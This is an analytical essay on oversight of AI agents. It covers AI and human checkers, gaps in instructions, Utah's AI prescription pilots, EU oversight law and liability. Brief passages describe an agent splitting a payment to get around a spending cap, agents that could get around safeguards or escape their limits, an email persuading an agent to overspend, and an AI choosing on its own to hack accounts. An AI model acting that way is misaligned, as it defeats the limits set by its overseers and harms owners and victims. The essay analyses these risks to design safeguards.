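Catalini and colleagues consider this and think it would create false confidence, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which also weakens majority votes among copies of a model. They represent these shared blind spots with a penalty that makes agents drift faster from what people want. The mechanism is plausible, but they assume the penalty is large and don't measure it.

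Suppose an AI agent gets 10% of a business's refunds wrong, each error costs the owner $100, and checking a refund herself costs $5. If an AI checker catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the refunds remain wrong. Those errors cost an average of $2 per refund, so she can skip her own check. If the checker catches only 20% because it shares the agent's blind spots, 8% remain wrong, at an average cost of $8 per refund, and she should keep checking. If she assumes the checker catches 80% when it catches only 20%, she will lose $8,000 to errors for every 1,000 refunds while saving $5,000 on checks.

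Even the weaker checker may be worth running as a first filter. At five cents a case, it would pay for itself by catching one error in every 2,000 refunds. But AI checks can cost much more on long jobs. Liu and Li describe *Tokenomics*, a study of software agents in which code review used a large share of the tokens because the agents kept resending all the code.

The owner can test the checker by reading a random sample of the refunds it approved. Finding no errors in about 60 would support the claim that under 5% of its approvals are wrong. This addresses the worry about false confidence well when errors cost little and there are many cases. When an error costs $10,000, she may still need a sample of thousands, so the AI checker saves her little work.

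As with an agent that corrects its own work, evidence from outside the model is usually a better safeguard. The courier's delivery record can expose a false claim in the customer's email that two models would both accept.

Catalini and colleagues accept that people can rely on AI for mathematical proofs and protein structures, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. But they count any check that software can measure, such as an automatic test of a program, as part of the machine's work. "Checking" in their model means whatever is left for people, so checking stays human partly by definition. The more useful prediction is that the checking left for people will stay large and expensive, which could turn out to be false for one kind of work after another.

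### What people miss when they check

The case against AI checkers is weaker if human checkers also miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several jobs at once and could watch it, correct it and read its log. The table counts the attempts that reached an answer.

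| Job | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the one failed pizza order, the log showed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. In half of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the people affected noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

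The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished jobs, and asked participants whether each answer was correct. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people identified 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%, but took longer. The jobs differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

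In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full log and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants' overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so that small gain came from no longer rejecting two right answers. The new display helped them catch errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. Their average confidence in those cases rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

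This check caught 13 of 24 errors, whereas the first calculation assumed it would catch them all. It took just under four minutes on average, which would cost the owner close to $5. If each error costs $100, the check would be worth paying for only if more than about 9% of results were wrong. She would also need about 110 apparently clean cases, instead of 60, to support the claim that the error rate is under 5%.

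These studies are small, and the researchers wrote the checklists by hand, so software might write worse ones. People could do better in practice, since they know their own work better than a set of invented tasks. They could also do worse, because participants were told to look for errors and could redo the work in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. Another limitation is that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied answers to questions, while the owner has to judge negotiations.

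Some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfectly attentive checker, because the right answer can depend on what the user wants. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, such as by using the average, the highest price or the weekend price. Each of them had to choose a method before they could check the agent's answer.

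## Dealing with cases the instructions do not cover

Instructions often leave out details, such as which day's aquarium price to use. Open settings have many such gaps, and several economists and philosophers think better models won't easily overcome the difficulty they create. Some claim only that somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth, while others claim that nobody can build a machine that copes with an open setting at all.

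### Deciding what an outcome is worth

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction uses available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A bank would hardly need judgment if it knew for certain which payments were fraudulent. Because it doesn't know, it has to weigh the harm of paying a thief against the harm of refusing an honest customer.

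Suppose that paying a thief costs the bank $200 and refusing an honest customer costs it $10 in lost goodwill. The bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If refusing an honest customer costs $50 instead, the threshold rises to 20%. So if a program estimates a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second.

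Prediction can even be worthless without judgment. In the simplest version of the model, someone chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. For example, the shop owner can accept her kettle supplier's standard compensation, worth $600, or cancel the order and buy elsewhere. Winter sales are equally likely to be strong or weak. Until she thinks it through, she considers cancelling equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing, whether sales are strong or weak.

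| What she knows | Expected value of her choice |
|---|---|
| Neither how sales will go nor what cancelling is worth | $600 |
| How sales will go | $600 |
| What cancelling is worth in each case | $700 |
| Both | $800 |

A perfect sales forecast doesn't help her on its own, because she still can't tell whether she should cancel when sales are strong. Once she has worked that out, the forecast is worth $100, not counting the time she spends thinking. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better prediction usually makes judgment more valuable.

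The number of situations to judge doubles with each yes-or-no feature of a dispute, such as whether the goods are late or whether the holidays are near. Twenty such features give 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible versions. Judging them all at one minute each would take the owner almost nine years of full-time work.

The problem is smaller than that number implies. If the owner can predict which situation she is in, she only has to judge that one. Features also often matter separately. If their effects add up, she needs 20 numbers to describe her preferences, and allowing for interactions between every pair of features adds another 190. Disputes are difficult when many features interact.

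Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines can handle common situations, because people already know what to do in them, and also the most obscure ones, because nobody knows a better response than a default, which a machine can apply as well as a person. People would handle the cases in between, which a machine can recognise but which come up too rarely for anyone to have settled the answer in advance. On this view, the most complex tasks "may be more, not less, amenable to automation". This is a useful correction to the usual view that machines will get the simple cases and people the complicated ones, but it depends on having a tolerable default. A bank can refuse a strange payment, but a shop that ignores a strange email from a supplier may not get its kettles.

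Their account assumes that AI cannot work out what a person values outside simple experiments in closed settings. That was already a little too strong in 2019, when computer scientists had methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and it is much too strong now. A language model looking for a conference hotel will usually choose one near the venue without being told to.

However, a model that knows what most people want doesn't necessarily know how much money this owner would give up to have her kettles before the holidays. The agent could ask her whether she would accept $300 less for delivery by December 10, and it could learn much of what it needs to know from a few questions like that. If she hasn't made up her mind, a model or her husband might predict what she will decide, but she could reasonably object if either made the decision for her.

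The remaining argument is mostly about the owner's time, which people often choose not to spend. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would lead to better ones. Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of judgment. Better tools in that analysis always increase the value of spotting an opportunity to start or improve something, but may not increase the value of knowing which action to take.

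### Gaps in contracts and instructions

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. An ideal contract would specify what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why nobody writes one. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee is expensive. A court may be unable to verify some of the facts. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

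Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a borrowed example to show how the same problem affects AI. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, because law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. She knows that the owner could charge her for the vase, that she might lose her job or her reputation, and that she would feel bad about breaking it.

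A general rule such as "change as little as possible" wouldn't solve the robot's problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think a machine needs to be able to predict what the people around it would condemn, and to count that as a loss, rather than be given a fixed list of values.

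They also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. They cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a developer who trained a negotiating agent on the size of its discounts could easily get one that drives suppliers away to win larger discounts.

### One gap in the supplier dispute

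Suppose the owner tells her agent to get 15% off the late kettles and delivery before the holidays. The supplier replies that a factory fire injured two workers and caused the delay. The supplier can deliver in time if the shop pays the full invoice now, and it would like to discuss compensation in January. The owner's instructions don't cover a delay caused by a fire.

An agent that treated those instructions as complete would demand its 15%, and might point out how badly the supplier needs the cash. A decent employee would express sympathy and wouldn't use the injuries as leverage. She would check the contract, since many contracts excuse delays caused by fires. The fire doesn't explain the cracked lids, so she would keep that claim open. But she would ask the owner before paying, because that decision depends on how much the owner trusts this supplier.

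Nothing here is obviously beyond a language model, which has learned from much text about tact and contract law. The agent would have to notice that the email has changed the job and stop before promising anything.

### How well agents fill gaps

Knowledge of norms doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' shared views of everyday behaviour better than nearly all individual people. Its R² was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-5 reached 0.91, although its average error was larger. The models' mistakes were systematic.

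Agents do much worse when they have to discover that a requirement exists. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests that looked simple but had unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, which an agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the tests.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online checkout that keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to make it retry the payment, but the logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

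One study tested eight leading models on 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by looking through the project's files or running experiments. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with a partial instruction than with a full one. Feedback over four attempts didn't close the gap. Most failures came from poor use of evidence, such as never opening the file that held the needed information. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed helped, but not enough.

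The design of the test partly explains the size of the drop. An agent had to meet all five requirements to succeed, and the partial instructions never covered more than two. Real users leave out less. In 100 coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, 56% of the opening instructions lacked something necessary. The agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project. For most of the others, even an ideal agent would presumably have had to ask.

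Asking for clarification does not help with every gap in the instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 20,160 trials, varying how much agents knew about the goal, the context and the constraints. When the goal was vague or missing, many agents failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When the constraints were vague or missing, agents completed the work only 2.1 points less often than with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would allow much of the unfinished work to be completed but would not prevent most of the violations. That makes sense, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

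A new employee would break some unstated rules too, so a test that scores only AI systems can't show that gaps in instructions are a special problem for AI. But agents breaking these rules is still worrying for anyone who checks only whether the job got done, because the finished work can look fine even if the agent read a confidential file to produce it.

### Relationships and very long contracts

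Some instructions leave almost everything unspecified. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that might be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. They leave open how such agents should fill the gaps in their instructions and when the agents should defer to a person instead.

Companies manage human work that instructions do not fully cover partly through relational contracts, which are informal understandings that both sides respect because they value future business. Hadfield and Koh point out that these work without anyone listing every contingency. Developers usually train agents for narrower goals, such as the number of customers served, so an agent may gain nothing from a lasting relationship. Its owner does gain from one and can tell the agent to protect the relationship, but she would then have to explain what that means.

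Instructions could also leave fewer gaps. Agrawal and colleagues expect better prediction to make contracts more complete, because planning for a situation becomes worthwhile once people can tell when it has arisen. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) comments on Hadfield and Koh's work and asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any person could understand, and whether anyone should be liable for it.

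Of five challenges in using agents, Bryan ranks explaining the task as the easiest, followed by making sure that the agent tries to do it. He thinks it is harder to handle other parties' reactions and to get information from people who may prefer to hide it, and hardest to get partners and regulators to allow the agent to act. If he is right, agents could become very good at filling gaps in their instructions and still have trouble buying parts for a car maker.

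### Knowledge that is local, and chances nobody can measure

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners couldn't run an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among countless people. Davidson, in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. He accepts that computers are very good at collecting information, meaning recorded facts. But he thinks AI can't access knowledge that people can't put into words (Polanyi's paradox again) or that arises only when they deal with one another. For example, a supplier may not know the lowest price it would accept until a good customer threatens to leave, so no database contains that price beforehand.

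This objection is serious when one computer is to plan a whole economy, but much weaker when an agent works for one shop. Davidson calls AI an "ex-ante, non-market mechanism", meaning that it works things out in advance and outside the market. That fits a model that has only learned from old records, but an agent can make an offer, see how the supplier reacts and make another. It would then take part in the process that Hayek thought produces the knowledge. If anything, the argument favours many agents working close to the facts over one large system at headquarters.

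An agent may still lack local facts that a person would pick up easily, such as what the supplier told the owner by phone. The owner can record her calls or write notes, but this takes time and may lose her some goodwill. The supplier also has good reason to hide its lowest price, but it would hide that from a human buyer too.

In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a number on the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. The shop's 300 past refund claims give the owner a fair idea of how many of the next hundred will be unusual. She has no such record for a kind of kettle that nobody has sold before. Economists who follow Knight say entrepreneurs use "judgment" in these cases, but they mean something broader than Agrawal and colleagues do. The owner may know exactly what a successful kettle would be worth to her and still have no idea how likely it is to succeed.

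Machines can't calculate these chances either, but people manage without doing so. Davidson describes the work of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied how people use rules of thumb that suit their surroundings. An owner might order a small batch first and never spend more than she can afford to lose, and a programmer can give an agent the same rule.

An agent can also run an experiment itself. For example, it could order 50 of each of three new kettles and see which sells before ordering more. At $20 per kettle, the trial risks at most $3,000. Some experiments are hard to repeat, because the holiday season comes once a year and a supplier remembers the last negotiation, but human buyers have the same difficulty.

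Van Den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, thinks none of this would be enough. In his view, entrepreneurs' creativity belongs to a complex system of mind, body and surroundings. A machine would have to simulate that system to emulate their creativity, and he thinks nobody can model the system adequately. One weakness of this argument is that an agent could replace an entrepreneur without simulating her, for example by finding profitable products with a method no entrepreneur would use.

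He also describes a school of thought in which the entrepreneur is an owner who bears the uncertainty of production with her own capital. An agent with no property can't do that, however skilled it is. This limit comes from the law, though, and Hadfield and Koh discuss the option of letting agents own assets and be sued in their own names.

### The argument that nobody can build such a machine

Van Den Hauwe takes his claim about modelling from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Their paper *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) defines an agent as an artefact that senses events in an open environment and acts on them. A self-driving car qualifies, but an assembly-line robot and an airport train on a closed track don't. Landgrebe and Smith take their test of an agent's intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The agent must be able to move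 around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to do what survival and reproduction require, as ants can.

Their argument depends on a contrast between two kinds of system. A *logic system*, such as a working steam engine, has a fixed set of variables and works the same way in different surroundings. It is also ergodic, which roughly means that a long enough record of its behaviour is a fair sample of everything it does. A *complex system*, such as a conversation or a group of children in a playground, has none of these features. The children may invent a new game at any moment, and nobody could predict it from a record of past games.

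The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent agent has to cope with an open environment, which complex systems dominate.
2. To build such an agent, engineers need a mathematical model of how it will interact with that environment. They can write the model themselves or get it by training on data.
3. A model needs a fixed set of variables, and a trained model also needs representative data.
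4. Complex systems keep acquiring new variables, and no sample of their behaviour is representative.
5. So no model of a complex system is good enough for an agent to rely on.
6. So nobody can build an intelligent agent, even one as intelligent as an ant.

Much of what the first four steps say is true. Waymo's engineers couldn't collect examples of every way a road crew might set out its cones, and the cars made mistakes that fit the fourth premise fairly well.

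The fifth step doesn't follow from them. They show at most that every model of a complex system will be wrong somewhere, but an inaccurate model may still be adequate for the job. Landgrebe and Smith mention that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods, though airlines use tomorrow's forecast and get a new one the next day. The important question is whether an agent can correct its errors before they do harm.

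Suppose a car's estimate of a pedestrian's position is initially off by 10 centimetres, and the error doubles every second. After ten seconds without a new measurement, the estimate would be off by about 100 metres. If the car measures her position ten times a second, the error grows by only about 7% between measurements. The car can therefore brake for her without predicting where she will be in ten seconds.

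People don't model such systems exactly either, so they would also fail if acting well required an exact model. Drivers, for example, get through cities without solving equations for every cyclist, though they have collisions fairly often.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope by other means. In the later book that Van Den Hauwe summarises, they say that people are complex systems themselves and simply interact with others, without computing anything. A computer has only its model. This may be true, but they would still have to show that a computed approximation, even one the computer constantly corrects, can never be good enough for the task. How good an approximation needs to be varies by task, and people have to find out by trying.

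Van Den Hauwe also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the problems people actually face have a lot of structure (dropped plates fall, for example), and a method can do well by exploiting it. The theorem would also apply to any search method a human brain used.

Later developments have undercut Landgrebe and Smith's examples. In 2021 they wrote that chatbots apparently still couldn't book a flight smoothly, and that a chatbot capable of sustained, spontaneous conversation was "unreachable". They also used the example of a car in dense San Francisco traffic to argue that developers could never gather adequate training data. People now have long conversations with language models every day, and Waymo's cars carry passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat.

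They could point out that those cars rely on prepared maps, remote staff and frequent repairs by engineers. They also accept that "narrow AI" can be very useful, even when it deals with living things. But that exception could be broad enough to defeat their whole argument. If a taxi service in a busy city counts as narrow, an online shop probably does too, and then their theorem is no reason for its owner to keep her agent away from suppliers.

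### What would count against each argument

The arguments disagree about whether the difficulty will last, so different observations would count against them.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has to judge what outcomes are worth | A cost in people's time, which falls as models get better at inferring preferences | Principals approve of an agent's choices as often as a human assistant's, after answering no more questions |
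| Instructions have gaps | A limit until machines can notice and apply unstated norms, then a cost | Agents lose no more than new employees do when a user leaves something out |
| Knowledge is local | A permanent limit on central planning, but only a cost for an agent on the spot | A system that uses only headquarters' records buys as well as local managers do |
| Some chances can't be measured | The cost of experiments, or a permanent limit if Van Den Hauwe is right | Businesses run by agents do as well on average as those run by people with similar capital |
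| Nobody can model complex systems | A permanent limit | A machine copes for years with changes that its makers neither foresaw nor repaired |

Most of these tests need a comparison with people. A tester who reports only that agents missed half of the unstated requirements hasn't shown that an employee would have found them.

The test for entrepreneurs also needs a count of the failures. Suppose that each agent-run shop has a 10% chance of making a profit in its first year. If someone starts 20 of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one will make a profit, and people will hear about the ones that do.

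The last test is the hardest to apply because engineers have good reason to repair a machine as soon as they find a fault. No operator would let a fleet of driverless taxis keep driving into closed lanes for a year to see whether the cars learn to avoid them on their own. It would be safer to test software agents in an isolated copy of a business, provided the testers keep introducing changes the developers haven't seen.

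## Setting the terms for running without supervision

Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised next week can decide what it may do, how much it can lose before anyone checks, and when it has to stop, even though economists and philosophers haven't settled whether machines will ever cope with open settings. Governments make similar decisions when other people's health is at stake. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments, and the state has published many of the terms.

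### Utah's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot lets adults in Utah get a first prescription through an app without seeing a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month. The AI uses structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face. The company says the system can only select from preapproved treatments, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

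The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for one company for 12 months. The relief covers only the activities in the company's approved proposal, and the state does not endorse the product.

Physicians check the AI's prescriptions less as evidence builds up. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. Later, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports instead that two independent physicians approve each early prescription, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

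The pilot includes some version of each condition that people commonly attach to unsupervised work.

| Condition | What it is for | Version in the Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Limited actions | Ruling out whole classes of mistake | Creams and gels only |
| A cap on spending or volume | Limiting the damage before anyone notices a fault | 100 patients in the first stage |
| Reversibility | Leaving time to repair a mistake | Low-risk treatments that a patient can stop using |
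| Approval for listed actions | Catching errors before they take effect | Physicians approve every prescription at first |
| A duty to stop and ask | Passing unsuitable cases to a person | Blocks or hand-overs for minors, pregnancy and severe acne |
| Records | Finding errors later and measuring how common they are | Monthly safety summaries and decision logs that outside auditors review |
| A named person who answers for the result | Giving somebody a reason to prevent harm | A licensed physician is the prescriber of record |

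The limit on actions is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. As long as ordinary software enforces the list, the AI can't order isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, however badly it misjudges a patient. For the same reason, the state wants future proposals for new prescriptions to have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails."

A duty to stop works best if nobody loses money when the system stops. Utah's AI office tells companies to treat a hand-over to a person as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing from fewer hand-overs. Some sellers of customer-support agents do gain from fewer hand-overs, because they charge only for cases the agent resolves.

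The company must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

### What 100 and 500 clean cases would show

By the sample-size rule, 100 cases without an error support the claim that the error rate is under about 3%, with 95% confidence. With 500 such cases, the upper limit is about 0.6%.

Reviewers will probably disagree with the system at least once in 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. At a 96% agreement rate, 100 cases would produce four disagreements on average, and the chance of none is under 2%.

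The state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions under which the AI must block a case or hand it over. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would still reach 95% in about 18% of 100-case trials, but in under 1% of 500-case trials. It is therefore sensible that the office asks for hundreds of cases before it relaxes review.

If physicians disagree among themselves, that also limits how often an AI can agree with them. Slides from the State of Utah on an earlier pilot for prescription renewals, run by a company called Doctronic, report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results came from a small sample, reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians.

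A perfect record on hard stops may be weaker evidence than it looks. If 5% of Nolla's patients meet one, 100 patients would include only five such cases, and a system that catches all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45%. Even a system that catches 25 out of 25 could have a miss rate of up to 11%. Testers could get better evidence by inventing patients who meet each hard stop, and Utah has outside organisations stress-test these safeguards.

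The state has already corrected a similar problem in the Doctronic pilot. Physicians originally had to review 250 prescriptions in total before the AI could work more independently, but they must now review 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, a group that made up 2% of renewals might have had about five reviews.

Sampling gives much less protection to an individual patient. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions in a month and three were wrong, a random 10% audit would have about a 27% chance of catching at least one. The audit is mainly useful for noticing when errors have become common. Physicians also review every reported adverse event, which helps when the patient can tell that something went wrong.

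The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. This only partly answers the objection, because an AI that misjudges a case may also fail to recognise that it is complex. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals with the state's AI office.

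### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can get a loan. An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

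A person can hold these powers without approving every action. One person might oversee many decisions if she can follow what the system is doing and intervene in time. A stop button isn't enough if stopping causes harm, as it can when a driverless taxi is in a freeway lane. Pausing a negotiation may also leave a supplier without an answer by the deadline.

The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is the weakest part. An overseer can complete a course on it and still approve whatever appears on her screen. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". A regulator would learn more by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches.

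Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

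### How liability changes a firm's decisions

The break-even rule depends on how much of the damage the firm would pay for. If a check costs $5 and an error causes $10,000 in damage, a firm that pays in full should check when the error rate is above 0.05%. If only one victim in five makes a claim, the firm expects to pay $2,000 per error, so checking saves it money only above 0.25%. If its terms of service freed it from paying, it would have little reason to check beyond protecting its reputation.

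Utah bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of use. Companies in the prescribing pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside money to pay claims themselves.

Insurance protects patients if a small company runs out of money, but it can also weaken the company's incentive to be careful. If the premium stays the same however many mistakes the AI makes, the insurer pays for them instead of the company. A premium that rises with the number of claims restores some of that incentive. Doctronic has bought a policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK.

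Liability may not justify checking everything. Suppose a physician's review of an acne prescription costs $10, about the price of two months of Nolla's cheapest subscription. If 0.6% of prescriptions are wrong, the review is worth its cost only if the average error costs more than about $1,700. Most mistakes with an acne cream probably cost less than that, but missing a skin cancer could cost far more. So it makes sense to stop the AI in the few cases where an error would be serious and relax review elsewhere.

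The person named as responsible for an unsupervised AI system may have little control over it. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and that the company accepts liability for itself and its physicians. The physician may not see most of those prescriptions. He can still prevent harm if he has the power to change the rules or halt the system, but otherwise his main role is to take the blame.

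The pilots also leave some legal questions open. The abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. Patients can still sue, and a state can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

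Naming a responsible person also matters because people readily blame the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people judge an invented case in which an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, people rated her blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When she had only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack on its own, they rated her at 50 and the AI at 74. Jurors might reason differently, but if they don't, a user could escape some of the blame by giving her agent vaguer instructions, and the AI has no money to pay the victims.

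### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, whatever the terms. They mean systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". In less autonomous systems, developers decide which functions exist, and the model at most chooses which ones to use, when and how.

Mitchell and colleagues consider 14 values, including privacy, security and safety, and find that many risks grow as people give up control. When developers control the code an agent can use, they can contain a breach, for instance by blocking the agent's communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a breach the developers didn't foresee, or get around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can bring benefits such as efficiency, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy,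 so they prefer systems that leave people some control.

In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but it is less useful as a guide to routine decisions such as refunding a lamp. The people also had independent evidence, and an officer with only the faulty computer's reading would have had little basis for rejecting it.

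The case against fully autonomous agents depends largely on how they are defined. The top level in the paper's table includes any system in which a model creates and runs new code. That would cover ordinary coding agents, which have clear benefits. The paper's narrower definition refers to constraints, so it excludes a coding agent confined to a container. The case is much stronger against agents that can escape their limits, since few owners have any reason to want them.

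Critics of demands for human control usually reply that constant approval becomes a formality and sacrifices real benefits. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, its user spends 50 minutes a day on them and will probably start approving them without reading. Many experienced Claude Code users had turned on automatic approval by early 2026. Claude could hardly have worked for 11 days on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem if a mathematician had needed to approve every step.

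This reply is right about constant approval, but Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for that. They want people to be able to override an agent and keep it within boundaries. Limits outside the agent's control can do much of this without interrupting anyone. For example, an agent given a prepaid card with $300 on it can't spend $5,000, even if a fraudster's email persuades it to try.

### Terms for the shop's two jobs

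The owner of the invented shop could start with these terms.

| Condition | Refund claims | Supplier disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Read orders and courier records, pay refunds, reply to customers | Read the contract and emails, draft replies, send a few fixed messages such as a request for photographs |
| Caps | $100 per order and $300 per day | No payments |
| Reversibility | The shop can reverse a payment | The shop can't withdraw a promise, so the agent makes none |
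| Approval | None for claims within the policy | Every email except the fixed messages |
| Stop and ask | Claims outside the policy, conflicting records, or a second claim from one address within a month | New facts, such as a factory fire |
| Records | The evidence and reason for each decision | Each draft, with the emails and contract terms it relies on |
| Who answers | The owner, or a named employee when she is away | The owner |
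| Expiry | After six months, or when the developer changes the model | When the dispute ends |

The daily cap limits how much she can lose to bad refunds between reviews. If she reviews the account once a week, the most she can lose is $2,100. She can choose a suitable cap by working backwards from a loss she could afford.

The supplier terms save her less time, because she still has to read nearly everything the agent sends. She could let it send any email that doesn't mention money, but a sentence such as "we accept that the packaging was our choice" could lose her the dispute without mentioning a price. Fixed messages are safer because she knows exactly what they commit her to.

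### How the terms fail

A cap on each payment does little against many small false claims. If 60 people each file one for $90, the agent could pay out $5,400 without breaking the $100 limit. The daily cap would stop it after three payments, but an honest customer who filed the fourth claim would then have to wait, and a fraudster could use up the daily cap every morning.

An agent might also get around a cap without any bad intent. Suppose it has to settle a $180 claim and its payment tool rejects anything above $100. It could finish the job by making two payments of $90. The tool should therefore apply the cap to the total paid on an order rather than to each payment.

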